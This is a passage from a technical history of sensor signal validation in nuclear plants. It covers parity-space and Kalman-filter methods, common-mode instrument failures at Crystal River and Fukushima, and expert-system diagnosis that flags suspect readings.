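A power plant has many more pumps, valves and pipes than a research reactor. C. H. Meijer and colleagues addressed this in *On-line power plant signal validation technique utilizing parity-space representation and analytic redundancy* (1981). Their design used small models of the steam generators and feedwater system instead of one large model. Each small model relied on nearby measurements and could use a neighboring quantity once the program had validated it.

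Once the program has validated a pump's speed and the pressures on either side, it can calculate the flow from the pump's known performance. That result can help identify a faulty flowmeter. The program can then use the validated flow to check the steam flow, by balancing the water entering the steam generator against the steam leaving it.

Small models are easier to build, and separate processors can run them at the same time. They also leave fewer places to look when a check fails. But the order of the checks matters. If the program uses the feedwater flow to validate the steam flow, it cannot then use that steam flow as independent evidence for the feedwater flow. The chain has to start with quantities that have enough sensors of their own. Any error that passes the first check goes on to the next model.

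Meijer and colleagues tested the design on a simulated plant, in both steady and changing conditions, and it correctly isolated various sensor failures. They thought its ability to also detect failures in other equipment would be extremely useful in a system for diagnosing plant disturbances. In *Signal validation for nuclear power plants* (1983), Deckert, Fisher and colleagues described tests of the method with realistic noise in the simulated readings and reported that it could also isolate failures of plant components.

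These tests show that the logic worked when the models closely matched the simulated plant. A real plant also has leaks, deposits and worn parts that its designers may not have modeled. Simulations that omit these cannot show how often they would cause false alarms.

### Kalman filters for a whole component

Other researchers used Kalman filters to model all the measurements on a component together, an approach Ray and colleagues had decided against. The studies Ray and colleagues had in mind were by J. Louis Tylee and R. N. Clark, who both worked on the pressurizer, and M. Kitamura.

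In *Bias Identification in PWR Pressurizer Instrumentation Using the Generalized Likelihood-Ratio Technique*, Tylee (1981) simulated the pressurizer of the Loss-of-Fluid Test (LOFT) reactor, a small test reactor in Idaho. The filter tracked the pressure and the proportion of steam in the tank, using one pressure sensor and one level sensor. Fifty seconds into a simulated disturbance, Tylee added 0.5 inches to the level reading. The program detected the error three seconds later, estimated it at 0.54 inches and correctly placed its start at 50 seconds.

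The program considered each moment in the previous ten seconds as a possible starting time for a sensor error. For each one, it found the size of error that best fitted the later residuals. It then calculated how many times more likely those residuals were with the error than without it, and raised an alarm if the highest of these ratios passed a threshold. Because the program looked back only ten seconds, the highest ratio began to fall about ten seconds after the error appeared, even though the sensor was still wrong. An operator display based on this method would have to keep the alarm on until someone had dealt with it.

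The level error also shifted the filter's estimate of the pressure, although the pressure sensor was healthy. When an error in one input distorts a model's estimates of other inputs, the effect is called spillover. It happens here because the filter uses every measurement to correct its estimate of the whole tank's state. A program that only compared each reading with the filter's estimate could therefore flag a healthy sensor as faulty. Tylee's test reduced this risk by calculating in advance how an error in each sensor would affect all the residuals.

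The test conditions favored the method. Tylee generated the simulated readings with the same equations that the filter used in simplified form, so the model was almost right by design. It also assumed that the flow between the pressurizer and the rest of the reactor system was known. *A generalized likelihood ratio approach to detecting and identifying failures* (1982), Tylee's next paper on the method, used a more detailed model and actual pressurizer data to find a bias in one of three level sensors. This is stronger evidence, but for only one kind of fault.

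Engineers can limit spillover by running several filters, each corrected by a different instrument. A fault in one instrument then affects only one filter, and the others still agree. This works only if each instrument's readings, combined with the model, are enough to estimate the state of the whole component. Clark and Campbell (1982), in *Instrument Fault Detection in a Pressurized Water Reactor Pressurizer*, used five filters to check five instruments in a simulation of the LOFT pressurizer. Tylee (1983), in *On-line failure detection in nuclear power plant instrumentation*, also used one filter per instrument and compared the filters' estimates with each other.

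The same approach can estimate the reading of an instrument that has already failed. In *Estimation of Failed Sensor Outputs*, Tylee (1987) combined the estimates from a set of filters to reconstruct the missing reading, tested the method on data from a small nuclear plant, and discussed its use in safety parameter displays. Once the estimate replaces the sensor, however, the display depends on the model for that quantity, and the estimate can no longer serve as an independent check because there is no working sensor to compare it with.

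Tylee hoped to extend the pressurizer work to a complete plant. In a wider model, measurements from distant parts of the plant can help check each other, but one wrong assumption can affect the residuals for many sensors. In a set of small models, a mistake about one pump mainly affects the sensors near it, until an uncorrected value enters a neighboring calculation.

### Relations that tolerate model error

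Some physical relationships are more reliable than others, and the MIT reactor provides an example. The program could calculate the heat carried by the coolant in two ways:

- From the flow and the temperature difference: 143.0 × 4,175 × 7.77 ≈ 4.64 MW.
- From the heat exchangers, which pass on about 179,000 watts for each degree between the primary and secondary coolant: 179,000 × (46 − 20) ≈ 4.65 MW.

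The close match is unsurprising, since Ray and colleagues used measurements from steady operation to set the heat exchanger coefficient. If deposits later built up in the tubes and reduced the coefficient by 10 percent, the heat exchanger calculation would be wrong by almost 0.5 MW. The heat capacity of water would not change, so the flow calculation would remain accurate as long as its sensors did.

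If engineers expect such deposits, they can choose a coefficient that limits the largest error. A value of 170,000, about halfway between the values for clean and dirty tubes, would give an error of roughly 0.23 MW in either condition. A coefficient set for clean tubes would give no error when they are clean, but about twice that error when they are dirty.

Chow and Willsky (1984), in *Analytical redundancy and the design of robust failure detection systems*, turned this idea into a general design method. They divided fault detection into two stages, calculating residuals and deciding what they mean, and argued that the first stage should be made as insensitive as possible to errors in the model. Their method looks for the combination of readings whose residual, r, is smallest in the worst plausible case:

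minimize, over the possible combinations, the maximum of E[r²] over the plausible models

E[r²] is the average squared residual when nothing has failed. If a relation passes this test, its residual stays close to zero in a healthy plant even if the engineers' model is somewhat wrong.

With Lou and Verghese, the same researchers soon pointed out the method's drawbacks. Chow, Lou and colleagues (1984), in *Redundancy Relations and Robust Failure Detection*, noted that the calculation was difficult, that its answer depended on the plant's operating conditions and that it did not easily produce a ranked list of relations. They proposed a simpler method:

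1. Choose a limited number of models that represent the plausible range, such as a plant with clean, partly dirty and very dirty heat exchangers.
2. For each model, work out which patterns of readings can occur in normal operation.
3. Use singular value decomposition, a standard matrix calculation, to find the combinations of readings that stay closest to zero across all the models.

The calculation ranks the combinations and gives each a number that measures how far it deviates from zero. Engineers can give more weight to likely conditions. They can also include sensor noise, so that combinations that suppress it rank higher.

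The most robust relation may still be poor at detecting a particular fault. Consider a check that compares a tank's change in level with the flows in and out:

r = L(now) − L(before) − (inflow − outflow) × time / (density × area)

If the level gauge has been reading 10 cm too high throughout, the error cancels because it is in both level readings. The check can detect this error only when it first appears. A flowmeter error instead starts small and grows with time. If the tank has an area of two square meters and the inflow meter reads 1 kilogram per second too high, the discrepancy is half a millimeter after one second and 30 cm after ten minutes.

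Chow and colleagues therefore described a second version of their method, for detecting a chosen fault. It favors relations that stay small in a healthy plant and become large when that fault is present. Engineers have to specify the fault in advance, so they still have to imagine what might go wrong.

They also recommended keeping the reliable relations separate from the doubtful ones, which is difficult in a filter built on a single overall model. They drew on a fault detection system for an experimental F-8 aircraft, which they considered by far the most successful flight-tested use of analytic redundancy at the time. Its designers had examined the reliability of each information source individually. The small models in the 1981 power plant design also allow this separation, although engineers still have to determine how reliable each model is.

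### From trials to power plants

The Electric Power Research Institute sponsored further work to bring signal validation into operating plants. *Epri-Sponsored Demonstration of Signal Validation at BWR and PWR Nuclear Stations* (Deutsch, Deyst and colleagues, 1985) described planned demonstrations on both main types of US reactor, with groups of utilities reviewing the work. The demonstrations were meant to support the safety parameter displays that plants were about to install.

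*Validation and integration of critical PWR signals for safety parameter display systems* (1986) describes a project to develop software for Millstone 2 in Connecticut. The engineers started with the safety functions that the display had to monitor, then listed the variables that described each function and the sensors that measured each variable. The number of sensors determined which checks they could use. At the time of the paper, they had preliminary programs for variables with several sensors, but were still working out the basic design of programs that needed more complex physical relationships.

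By 1987 the project had also produced software for Millstone 3, a larger plant from a different manufacturer. *Validation of critical signals for the safety parameter display system* (1987) reports that the designs covered 15 variables needed for six critical safety functions. The engineers tested the software off line, meaning on stored data, using recorded readings from the plants, simulated plant behavior, and artificial values that forced the program through each branch of its logic. Recorded readings contain real noise but may include few faults. Tests with artificial values can show that the code follows its rules, but not whether those rules suit a real accident.

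Northeast Utilities, which ran the plants, then added signal validation to the live displays at both units. According to the *User's guide for signal validation software* (1987), the program applied the parity-space method to independent sensors measuring the same quantity, with extra logic for measurements that overlapped only partly. The guide confirms that the software reached control rooms, but it is better evidence for the practical use of redundant sensors than for that of elaborate plant models.

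The University of Tennessee and Combustion Engineering combined several methods in one system. Each method was a separate module that examined the signals in parallel with the others. Holbert and Upadhyaya (1990) explain in *An Integrated Signal Validation System for Nuclear Power Plants* that each module used fuzzy logic, which allows degrees of truth between false and true, to assign a signal a degree of confidence instead of a simple pass or fail. A program called the system executive then combined the modules' results into a final decision. Engineers could add or remove modules to suit a plant.

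Combining different methods helps if they have different weaknesses. If a comparison between two similar sensors misses a slow drift, an estimate from the rest of the plant might still reveal it. But modules that share a faulty measurement or a wrong assumption about the plant could all make the same mistake, giving the executive more apparent support for a wrong answer.

*Signal validation in nuclear power plants* (1987) describes how the Tennessee group tested early versions of its modules with simulations and operating data from Millstone 3. Holbert and Upadhyaya later tested the complete system on data from a commercial pressurized water reactor and from EBR-II. Even with several methods available, the most difficult task was distinguishing process changes from measurement faults, according to the project's report, *Development and testing of an integrated signal validation system*. The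 open port at MIT had caused the same difficulty in a much simpler system.

The trials in these projects mainly tested whether a program could find a bad signal, and in most of them the designers chose the faults. None of the reported results compares operators' diagnoses with and without signal validation. A training simulator would allow this comparison, because crews could face the same accident and the same faulty instrument with the checks on or off. Engineers installed a Kalman filter on the simulator for the N Reactor, a US government reactor in Washington State. *Evaluation of a Kalman filter based power pressurizer instrument failure detection system* describes how the filter detected failed pressurizer instruments, but does not report whether it affected operators' decisions.

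## What happens when several instruments fail together?

Most of the faults in those trials affected one instrument at a time. In a common-mode failure, several instruments fail in the same way at the same time, often because they share a power supply, a pipe or a calibration mistake. Their readings may then agree closely even though all of them are wrong.

### Why comparison misses a shared error

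Suppose every reading contains the same error, c, as well as its own small error, e. Because H is a column of ones, the shared part can be written as Hc, and the parity vector becomes:

p = V(Hx + Hc + e) = VH(x + c) + Ve = Ve

Because VH = 0, the shared error disappears just as the true value does, so adding more gauges with the same error doesn't help.

An analytic measurement can reveal the problem, because it is calculated from other quantities, but it can also lose the vote. Suppose two sensors read too high by c and the calculated value is correct. The errors are (c, c, 0), which is the same as:

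(0, 0, −c) + (c, c, c)

The second part cancels, so p is exactly what it would be if both sensors were right and the calculated value were too low by c. With the three-sensor matrix, p is about (0.41c, 0.71c), which points to 60°, the direction for a low third reading. The program therefore rejects the calculated value, which is the only correct one.

Trusting the majority is reasonable when instruments fail independently. If each of two sensors has a 1 in 1,000 chance of failing, both will fail by coincidence about once in a million cases. But if a tenth of those failures come from a cause that affects both sensors, the chance of a double failure rises to about 1 in 10,000.

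### Identical drift at the MIT reactor

At MIT, Ray and colleagues added the same gradual drift to both temperature-difference sensors. The two sensors' readings continued to agree, and the program eventually isolated the calculated value as faulty.

At full load, the model calculated a value of 7.74°C, close to both sensor readings. If each of the three values had an error bound of 0.4°C, the program would reject the calculated value once both sensors had drifted upward by about 0.8°C. At that point, the average of all three values would be about 0.5°C too high. Removing the calculated value would increase the error to about 0.8°C, so the check would make the estimate worse.

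The alarm was still useful, since the two sensors alone would have given no sign of trouble. But it had several possible explanations:

- **The model was wrong.** Engineers might have used a poor value for one of its coefficients.
- **An input to the model was wrong.** If the power reading were about 10 percent too low, or the flow reading about 10 percent too high, the calculated difference would be roughly 0.8°C too low.
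- **The plant had changed.** A component might have failed, so that the model no longer described the plant.
- **Both sensors were wrong.** They might have drifted together from a common cause.

In each case, two sensors agree and the calculation differs from both. Ray and colleagues wrote that other information can usually show whether the sensors or the calculation is wrong, and in this test, inspecting all the sensor readings pointed to the two temperature sensors. But the researchers had introduced the drift themselves, so the test does not show how reliably an operator who didn't already know the answer would reach it.

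### Loss of instrument power at Crystal River

Crystal River Unit 3, a reactor in Florida, had two groups of "non-nuclear" instruments, X and Y, which measured temperatures, pressures, levels and flows. Each group had its own power supply. On February 26, 1980, while the reactor was running at full power, a short circuit cut off group X's supply. According to the NRC's *Partial Loss of Non-Nuclear Instrument System Power Supply During Operation* (1980), the power loss opened the pressurizer's relief valve and disabled the circuit that should have closed it when the pressure fell.

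The loss of power also sent false values to the integrated control system, which automatically adjusts the reactor, the feedwater and the turbine together:

| False signal | Response of the control system |
|---|---|
| Average coolant temperature fell to 570°F | Withdrew control rods, raising power to 103 percent |
| Temperature of the water leaving the reactor fell to 570°F, and the flow signal also fell | Cut feedwater to almost nothing |
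| Steam pressure at the turbine rose to 900 psi | Opened the turbine valves slightly |

Without feedwater, the steam generators could not remove enough heat. The reactor's pressure rose, and it shut down automatically after 14 seconds.

The signal for the water returning to the reactor had also moved to 570°F, from a normal 557°F. Together, the signals implied that water was passing through a reactor at full power without getting any hotter. A heat balance could have exposed this immediately, because the neutron detectors were not among the failed instruments. A test for readings at the end of their scale might have missed it, because 570°F is a plausible reading on its own.

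The NRC notice estimated that about 70 percent of the non-nuclear instrumentation was unusable or inaccurate. *OPE Evaluation of the Impact of Post TMI-2 NRC Requirements* (Hanrahan, 1980), an assessment for the agency's commissioners, put the loss at about half of the normal control room indications. The operators nevertheless closed the block valve within two and a half minutes, after an alarm showed a high level in the drain tank; that step had taken more than two hours at Three Mile Island. The operators also left the emergency injection running at full flow because they didn't have enough trustworthy information to justify reducing it.

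This kept the core cool, but it filled the pressurizer and forced water out through a safety valve. About 43,000 gallons of reactor water spilled into the containment building. Power returned to the instruments after 21 minutes. Hanrahan credited the operators' success largely to the training and procedures that regulators had required since Three Mile Island.

Those same requirements had also led to the short circuit, because they made plants install saturation meters, which show how close the coolant is to boiling. At Crystal River, a technician who could not see the connector had inserted a circuit card for one of these meters at a slight angle, and about two weeks later a bent pin caused the short. The meter was meant as a further check on the reactor's state, but its wiring created a new way for many existing instruments to fail together. The operators still had four working saturation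 meters and used them during the event.

On April 26, 1984, the plant lost power to group Y because the manufacturer had installed the wrong capacitor in its power supply. False signals again caused the control system to reduce feedwater, this time to one steam generator, and the reactor shut down after 18 seconds. NRC's *Plant Transients Induced by Failure of Non-Nuclear Instrumentation Power* (1984) reports that operators identified the false readings immediately and switched to the group X instruments. They stabilized the plant in about seven minutes without emergency injection.

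The plant's own report, Crystal River Unit 3's *Reactor Trip on High Reactor Coolant Pressure Following Loss of Non-Nuclear Instrumentation* (1984), compares the two events. The control room had valid readings of the vital quantities both times, but operators could clearly identify them only in 1984. After the first event, the plant had added a panel of redundant instruments and trained operators for this kind of failure, and the report credits these changes for the milder outcome. That is plausible, but the comparison is imperfect because the two failures affected different groups of instruments and the second did not open the relief valve.

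The 1984 failure also produced false values on the plant computer and false alarms. The operators had a separate panel to check, but a diagnostic aid that took its data from that computer would have received the false values.

A month earlier, operators at Rancho Seco, a similar plant in California, had made the opposite mistake by rejecting too many instruments. After an explosion and fire in the electrical generator, part of the group X supply failed for about four minutes. According to the NRC notice, many instruments moved to the middle of their scales and the "Power On" lights appeared to be off, so the crew thought they had lost all the non-nuclear instruments. They followed the procedure for a complete loss and started emergency injection by hand. The pressure rose, and a safety valve opened twice.

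### Level gauges on a shared water column

Instruments with separate power supplies can still fail together if they rely on the same physical assumption. The level gauges on a boiling water reactor's vessel use reference legs, like those on the Three Mile Island pressurizer. If a leg loses water, the gauge reads too high.

Several water level gauges can fail together if they share a reference column. According to the NRC's *BWR Water Level Redundancy*, a boiling water reactor typically has two reference columns, and a break in one makes every gauge connected to it show the maximum level. If each column serves two gauges, a break leaves two high readings against two correct ones, so a vote cannot identify the correct level. In 1989, the NRC decided not to require changes because it believed plants had suitable emergency procedures and were training operators to respond.

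Gas can empty a reference leg even when the leg hasn't broken. It dissolves in the water during normal operation and bubbles out when the reactor's pressure falls, pushing water out of the leg. In NRC's *Resolution of the Issues Related to Reactor Vessel Water Level Instrumentation* (1992), the staff accepted that plants could keep operating for the time being, partly because they thought the legs were unlikely to develop equal errors. The amount of gas in each leg depends on its leaks and shape, so they expected operators to notice that the gauges disagreed. They also expected automatic safety systems to start before the pressure fell far enough to cause large errors.

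On January 21, 1993, operators at Washington Public Power's Unit 2 saw a 32-inch error in the water level reading during an ordinary cooldown, and it took about two hours to disappear. NRC's *Resolution of Issues Related to Reactor Vessel Water Level Instrumentation in BWRs* (1993) called the problem "real and not theoretical" and concluded that it could occur even when pressure fell slowly. If someone opened the wrong valve during a cooldown and the vessel began to drain, large errors in several gauges could prevent the automatic system from stopping the leak. The plant owners' analysis found that, in the worst case, the core could reach 2,000°F in 16 minutes if nothing replaced the water.

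The 1993 event did not show that separate legs would develop equal errors, but the NRC staff no longer considered the existing precautions adequate for cooldowns. They asked plants to watch the gauges more closely immediately and to modify the equipment at the next cold shutdown. The NRC later reported that all the affected plants had made or committed to the changes.

### False agreement at Fukushima Daiichi

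Reference legs failed in a more extreme way at Japan's Fukushima Daiichi plant in 2011, after an earthquake and tsunami cut off the power it needed for cooling. At 9:30 p.m. on March 11, Unit 1's channel A level gauge showed water 0.45 meters above the top of the fuel. *Evaluation of plant status by the fuel range water level indicators*, an analysis by the plant's owner, TEPCO, concluded that the water was by then below the bottom of the fuel. Since the fuel was three meters tall, the gauge was reading at least 3.45 meters too high.

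Over the next three hours, the reading rose to 1.3 meters above the fuel, although nobody was adding water to the reactor. TEPCO attributes the rise to heat evaporating the water in the reference leg. At 1:55 a.m., channel B showed 0.53 meters above the fuel. Its reference leg had a longer horizontal section and held more water, which may be why channel B read about 0.8 meters lower than channel A.

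In 1992, the NRC staff had expected this kind of mismatch to warn operators. But both gauges wrongly indicated that water covered the fuel. An operator who noticed the disagreement and trusted the lower reading would still have overestimated the water level by more than three meters.

The gauges' later agreement did not reflect the water level in the reactor. The Japanese government's Investigation Committee, in *The Damage and Accident Responses at the Fukushima Dai-ichi NPS*, considered what would happen if water boiled away in both the reference leg and the pipe from the vessel. Evaporation would stop near the containment wall, because the pipes were cooler outside it. In Unit 1, the pipes passed through the wall at heights 6.9 meters apart, which would produce a constant pressure difference of −67.42 kilopascals (kPa).

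The gauge converted −78.53 kPa to 3,000 mm below the top of the fuel, and −1.06 kPa to 5,000 mm above it. The constant pressure difference would therefore give:

level = −3,000 + 8,000 × (78.53 − 67.42) / (78.53 − 1.06) ≈ −1,853 mm

Channel A settled at about −1,700 mm shortly after noon on March 12, and channel B settled at the same value about four hours later. Unit 3's gauges also stayed for hours near the values the committee calculated for them. If this explanation is right, the two channels in Unit 1 agreed because their pipes crossed the wall at the same heights, and would have shown the same level whether the vessel was empty or partly full.

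Other evidence supports the explanation. The readings stayed flat for long periods, even though adding water should have raised them and stopping the supply should have lowered them. When workers later refilled the reference legs at Units 1 and 2, they found much less water in them than expected. The committee thought the transmitters themselves had probably not malfunctioned, since this type had survived 38 days in hot steam during testing.

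The reactor pressure gauges used the same reference legs as the level gauges. If a leg lost enough water to lower its pressure by 10 kPa, the pressure gauge would read 10 kPa too low and the level gauge would read more than a meter too high. A single fault could therefore cause errors in both gauges, even though they measured different quantities, and the pressure error would be too small relative to reactor pressure to reveal the fault.

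### What each defense assumes

Separate power supplies protect against failures like those at Crystal River if they are separate all the way back to their sources. At Rancho Seco, one inverter (a device that converts direct current to alternating current) normally powered both groups of instruments, and another served as the backup for both. Operators also need to know which instruments depend on which supply. Separate power does not protect two gauges from a fault in a reference leg they share.

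Diverse sensors, which use different physical principles, can protect against a shared measurement error. In 1992, the NRC staff expected operators to use the pressure, temperature and humidity in the containment building as well as the level gauges. These readings do not depend on the reference legs. They show that water is escaping, but not how much is left. The drain tank alarm at Crystal River had the same limitation, although it was enough to show that the relief valve was open.

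After Fukushima, the trade publication Control Global suggested using another type of level detector, moving the reference leg outside the containment, or measuring the water in the leg and correcting for any loss. *Development of Water Level Gage Drift Recovery System*, which put the error at more than four meters, proposed refilling the leg instead. Correcting for the loss requires a sensor that can survive the accident, and refilling requires a supply of water and an intact pipe. Only the different detector would need no reference leg, but it would still have to withstand the same heat and radiation.

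Detecting a calibration drift shared by a group of instruments requires a reference outside the group. Analysis and Measurement Services sells software that compares each pressure transmitter with the average of its group, so that plants can calibrate transmitters less often. If the transmitters all drift the same way, the average drifts too, and the comparison can miss the drift. NRC staff raised this concern in *Draft Safety Evaluation by the U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission* and asked for evidence that it was not a problem.

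AMS replied in its *Response to Request for Additional Information* (2021) that shared drift was not a problem with existing nuclear-grade transmitters, and that its method identified drifting transmitters in about 99 percent of cases. It also agreed to limit how long a group of transmitters could run before technicians calibrated at least one of them. The NRC approved the method in August 2021, and by 2025 nearly half of US nuclear plants had contracted for it, according to AMS's *Online Calibration Monitoring*.

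The time limit protects against shared drift better than the 99 percent figure does, because calibration compares the transmitter with something outside the group. The protection is only partial, since the group could drift between calibrations. Calibration also tests the transmitter but not the water column connected to it, so a perfectly calibrated transmitter will still read too high if its reference leg is half empty.

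### Checking unlike variables together

*Generalized consistency checking of multivariable redundant measurements (GCCM) and common-mode failure detection* describes how engineers at the University of Tennessee tried to detect shared failures. Their program combined the direct readings of each variable with a model's prediction, then checked all the variables together for consistency. They wanted to separate sensor faults from real changes in the plant, even when most of the sensors for a variable had failed.

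The MIT drift test can illustrate the idea. Suppose both temperature-difference sensors read 8.57°C instead of 7.77°C. There are three ways to estimate the heat carried by the coolant:

- From the power sensors, after subtracting known losses: about 4.7 MW.
- From the temperatures on each side of the heat exchangers: about 4.65 MW.
- From the flow and the false temperature difference: 143.0 × 4,175 × 8.57 ≈ 5.12 MW.

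The first two estimates do not use the temperature-difference reading, and they roughly agree, so the error is probably in the flow or the temperature difference. Four flowmeters support the flow reading, so the temperature sensors are more likely to be wrong, even though they agree with each other. The MIT computer could not have made this comparison, because it had no reading of the secondary coolant's temperature.

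This reasoning assumes that the flowmeters are not all wrong as well. At MIT, all four determined flow from a drop in pressure, so a shared fault was possible. The reasoning also assumes that the heat exchangers still behave as the model predicts. Checking more variables leaves fewer explanations that fit, but each extra check relies on another instrument or physical relationship that could be wrong.

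The Tennessee group reported that the method worked in numerical experiments in which most of the sensors for several variables failed at once. *Signal validation using simultaneous consistency checking of multivariable measurements* added that the method still needed a systematic sensitivity test, which could show how large an error had to be before the program detected it. *Signal validation in nuclear power plants using redundant measurements* describes how the group also applied the method to data from a working pressurized water reactor, but the evidence that it could catch shared failures comes from the numerical experiments. Deckert and colleagues had also used simulations to show that analytic redundancy could isolate common-mode failures.

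A Tennessee thesis, *Comprehensive signal validation for nuclear power plants*, relied instead on past plant behavior. During a learning phase, the program recorded which combinations of readings occurred together. When a new combination did not match, the program tested whether an error in one signal could explain the mismatch, then tried errors in more than one. This could detect several sensors failing together, unless their false readings formed a combination the program had already recorded. But a real accident can also produce an unrecorded combination, and a program that looks only for bad signals could mistake the accident for an instrument fault.

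## Can the diagnosis itself reveal a bad sensor?

A program that looks only for accidents can mistake a faulty reading for a sign of one. In 1987, Chandrasekaran and Punch, two computer scientists at Ohio State University, proposed diagnosing the plant and checking its instruments together. In *Data Validation During Diagnosis, A Step Beyond Traditional Sensor Validation*, they observed that most artificial intelligence research on diagnosis assumed reliable data, and that the aids then available tried to validate data before the diagnosis began. They argued that a partly finished diagnosis can itself be used to check the data. Each suspected malfunction implies what the instruments should read, so if most of the evidence supports a malfunction but one reading doesn't fit it, that reading should be rechecked.

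Chandrasekaran and Punch give the example of a closed vessel with a cooling system and a pressure relief system. The temperature is too high, the cooling system's sensors read normal, and the relief valve's sensors indicate a failure, but the pressure reading is normal. In this example, the only possible explanations are that the cooling has failed, or that the relief system has failed and the extra heat has overwhelmed the cooling. The evidence favors the second explanation, but a relief system failure should have raised the pressure. Chandrasekaran and Punch therefore conclude that the relief system has failed and that the pressure sensor is wrong.

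### From a suspected malfunction to a suspect reading

The Ohio State method arranges possible malfunctions in a hierarchy, from general to specific. In the vessel example, "pressure system failure" is above "relief valve failure" and "valve control failure," while "cooling system failure" is above "condenser failure." The program starts at the top and works down only from malfunctions that the data support, so it doesn't need to consider the condenser once it has ruled out a cooling system failure.

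Hashemi, Hajek and Miller (1987), in *An Expert System for Sensor Data Validation and Malfunction Detection*, applied this method to a simplified model of a boiling water reactor, in which water boils inside the reactor vessel and the steam drives the turbine. They based the model on the Perry plant in Ohio. For each malfunction, the program compares the data with patterns that the engineers have stored in tables, and gives the malfunction a score from −3 ("definitely not") to +3 ("definite"):

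| Score | What the program does next |
|---|---|
| +2 or +3 | Examines the more specific malfunctions below this one |
| −1 to +1 | Examines them only if more data become available or it finds no other firm diagnosis |
| −2 or −3 | Ignores them until later in the diagnosis |

One of the tables covers an open safety relief valve. These valves release steam from the reactor into the suppression pool, a large body of water that condenses it. If an alarm indicates an open valve and the pool is hot, getting hotter and unusually full, the score is 3. If the pool readings are the same but there is no alarm, the score is 3*. The program still treats a valve as open, but the asterisk means that some of the data don't fit. The table marks the alarm signal as suspect, and the program adds that signal to a list of questionable data.

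The program also uses conclusions higher in the hierarchy to predict sensor readings. Once it has accepted a pressure system failure, for example, it can flag a normal pressure reading as suspect while it checks the relief valve. Sometimes the program can't accept a malfunction unless the conflicting reading supports it. The malfunction's score then stays low, but the program still lists the reading as suspect.

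The program works in a cycle:

1. Go through the hierarchy and list the questionable readings.
2. Check those readings against other information.
3. Correct any that are wrong and flag any that remain unresolved.
4. Go through the hierarchy again, and repeat until no reading is questionable or the user is satisfied with the answer.

A reading can be flagged as questionable and still be correct, because the program's expected reading may be out of date. Hashemi and colleagues give the example of a large loss-of-coolant accident, such as a major pipe break. The water level in the reactor should be low at first, but not after the plant has begun to recover. If the program were still set to expect a low level then, it would flag a correct reading.

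To settle such cases, the engineers gave each sensor its own list of further checks. These could use calculations, other conclusions from the diagnosis, and cause-and-effect relationships between quantities. The program could try the easiest or most reliable check first. In the version that Chandrasekaran and Punch describe, it started with hardware checks that did not normally run. If those failed to resolve the conflict, it showed the user every malfunction it had assessed using the reading and whether the reading had fitted each one.

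### Two valves and two wrong lights

Hashemi and colleagues illustrated the full cycle with an accident involving two sets of valves. The main steam isolation valves, on the pipes that carry steam from the reactor to the turbine, close when they shouldn't. The steam has nowhere to go, so the pressure rises and the safety relief valves open to release it. One of them then sticks open.

The control panel indicates the opposite in both cases. Its lights still show the isolation valves as open and the relief valve as closed, much as the relief valve light at Three Mile Island suggested a closed valve. On its first run, the program produced these scores:

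| Possible malfunction | Score |
|---|---|
| Loss-of-coolant accident | 0* |
| Closed main steam isolation valves | 0* |
| Turbine control valve in the wrong position | 3* |

The highest score went to the wrong malfunction, a fault in the turbine control valve. This valve regulates the steam entering the turbine, so it is a plausible cause when steam stops arriving and the isolation valves appear to be open. Without the asterisk, the operators would have received a confident but incorrect diagnosis.

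The program then checked the two questionable indications. For the relief valve, it used the temperature in different parts of the suppression pool and the pressure in the pipe that carries steam from the valve into the water. A valve stuck open keeps heating the water near its outlet, even if the panel light is off.

For the isolation valves, it compared the steam flow, the reactor pressure and the generator's electrical output. If the valves are closed, the flow should stop, the pressure should rise and the output should fall to zero. The generator output could show that the turbine had lost its steam, but not which valve had closed, since closing the turbine control valve would have the same effect. Steam flow is more informative because some flow would continue if only the turbine control valve had closed, as boiling water reactors can usually send some steam around the turbine to the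 condenser.

The program replaced both false indications and ran again. This time it correctly diagnosed the closed isolation valves and found no more questionable data. It did this without a second position indicator on either valve. However, the engineers had chosen the faults, and all the instruments the program used to correct the lights were working.

### Treating a sensor as one more component

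A different prototype program, LES, was developed for the Space Shuttle. It used a model of how the equipment worked and had no separate procedure for validating sensors. In *Diagnosis and Sensor Validation through Knowledge of Structure and Function*, Scarl, Jamieson and Delaune (1987) argued that, in a useful class of systems, a faulty sensor is no harder to diagnose than any other faulty part.

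LES monitored the loading of liquid oxygen into the Shuttle's external tank at the Kennedy Space Center. Loading began six to eight hours before launch, and a delay in tracing an abnormal reading could force NASA to abort the mission. *Knowledge-Based Diagnosis for Aerospace Systems* (Atkinson, 1988), a review for NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory, reports that developers had tested LES on recorded data from Shuttle missions. In typical examples it reached a diagnosis in about ten seconds, compared with up to 20 minutes for a human expert.

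The program predicted each sensor's reading from the commands operators had sent to the equipment. If a reading didn't match, the program traced the connections back through the model to find every component that could have caused the mismatch, including the sensor itself. It then tested each one by working out what else would happen if that component had failed.

Suppose a valve receives a command to open, but the flow sensor downstream reads zero. Either the valve has stayed shut or the sensor is broken. If the valve had stayed shut, the pressure downstream would be low. If a pressure sensor there gives the normal reading for an open valve, the program can rule out a shut valve and keep a broken flow sensor as a possible cause.

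In 1989, Scarl, in *Diagnostic Tolerance for Missing Sensor Data*, argued that this approach was more practical than writing rules that link patterns of readings to faults. For four sensors measuring the same quantity, Scarl counted the rules that a program would need to keep working as sensors failed:

- 1 rule to confirm that all four agree
- 4 rules to identify each possible faulty sensor
- 15 rules to replace the first one when one or more sensors are missing
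- 28 rules to replace the other four, with seven for each

That makes 48 rules. A model needs only a description of each of the four sensors and the information that they all measure the same quantity. If a sensor fails, the program leaves it out.

The Ohio State tables are also patterns linked to faults, so the objection applies to them. Chandrasekaran and Punch anticipated it and replied that engineers need to include only the combinations an expert considers reasonable or necessary, and that the hierarchy limits each table to a few relevant readings. This makes the work manageable, but the program may not recognize a conflict the expert didn't think of. A model can generate combinations nobody has listed, as long as it includes the components and connections involved.

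Scarl also described a shortcut for ruling out sensor faults. If engineers assume that only one fault can occur at a time, and two sensors disagree with the model, a fault in one sensor wouldn't explain the other's reading. The program can therefore clear both and look for a fault elsewhere in the equipment. If engineers allow up to N faults, the program can clear the sensors in the same way when more than N disagree with the model.

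This reasoning can fail if the sensors share a power supply. A single fault in the supply could make both readings wrong, and a program whose model omitted the supply would wrongly diagnose a fault in the equipment being measured. Scarl noted another exception: when a sensor's reading controls the equipment, a false reading can cause a real change, which makes the readings of working sensors differ from the model's predictions as well.

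The limit on the number of faults would also matter in the Ohio State valve example, which contains four faults: the closed isolation valves, the stuck relief valve and the two false indications. A program limited to one fault would reject the explanation that the isolation valves are closed, because the panel light indicates otherwise. Allowing more faults solves this but gives the program many more combinations to test, and Scarl acknowledged that any method has this difficulty with multiple faults.

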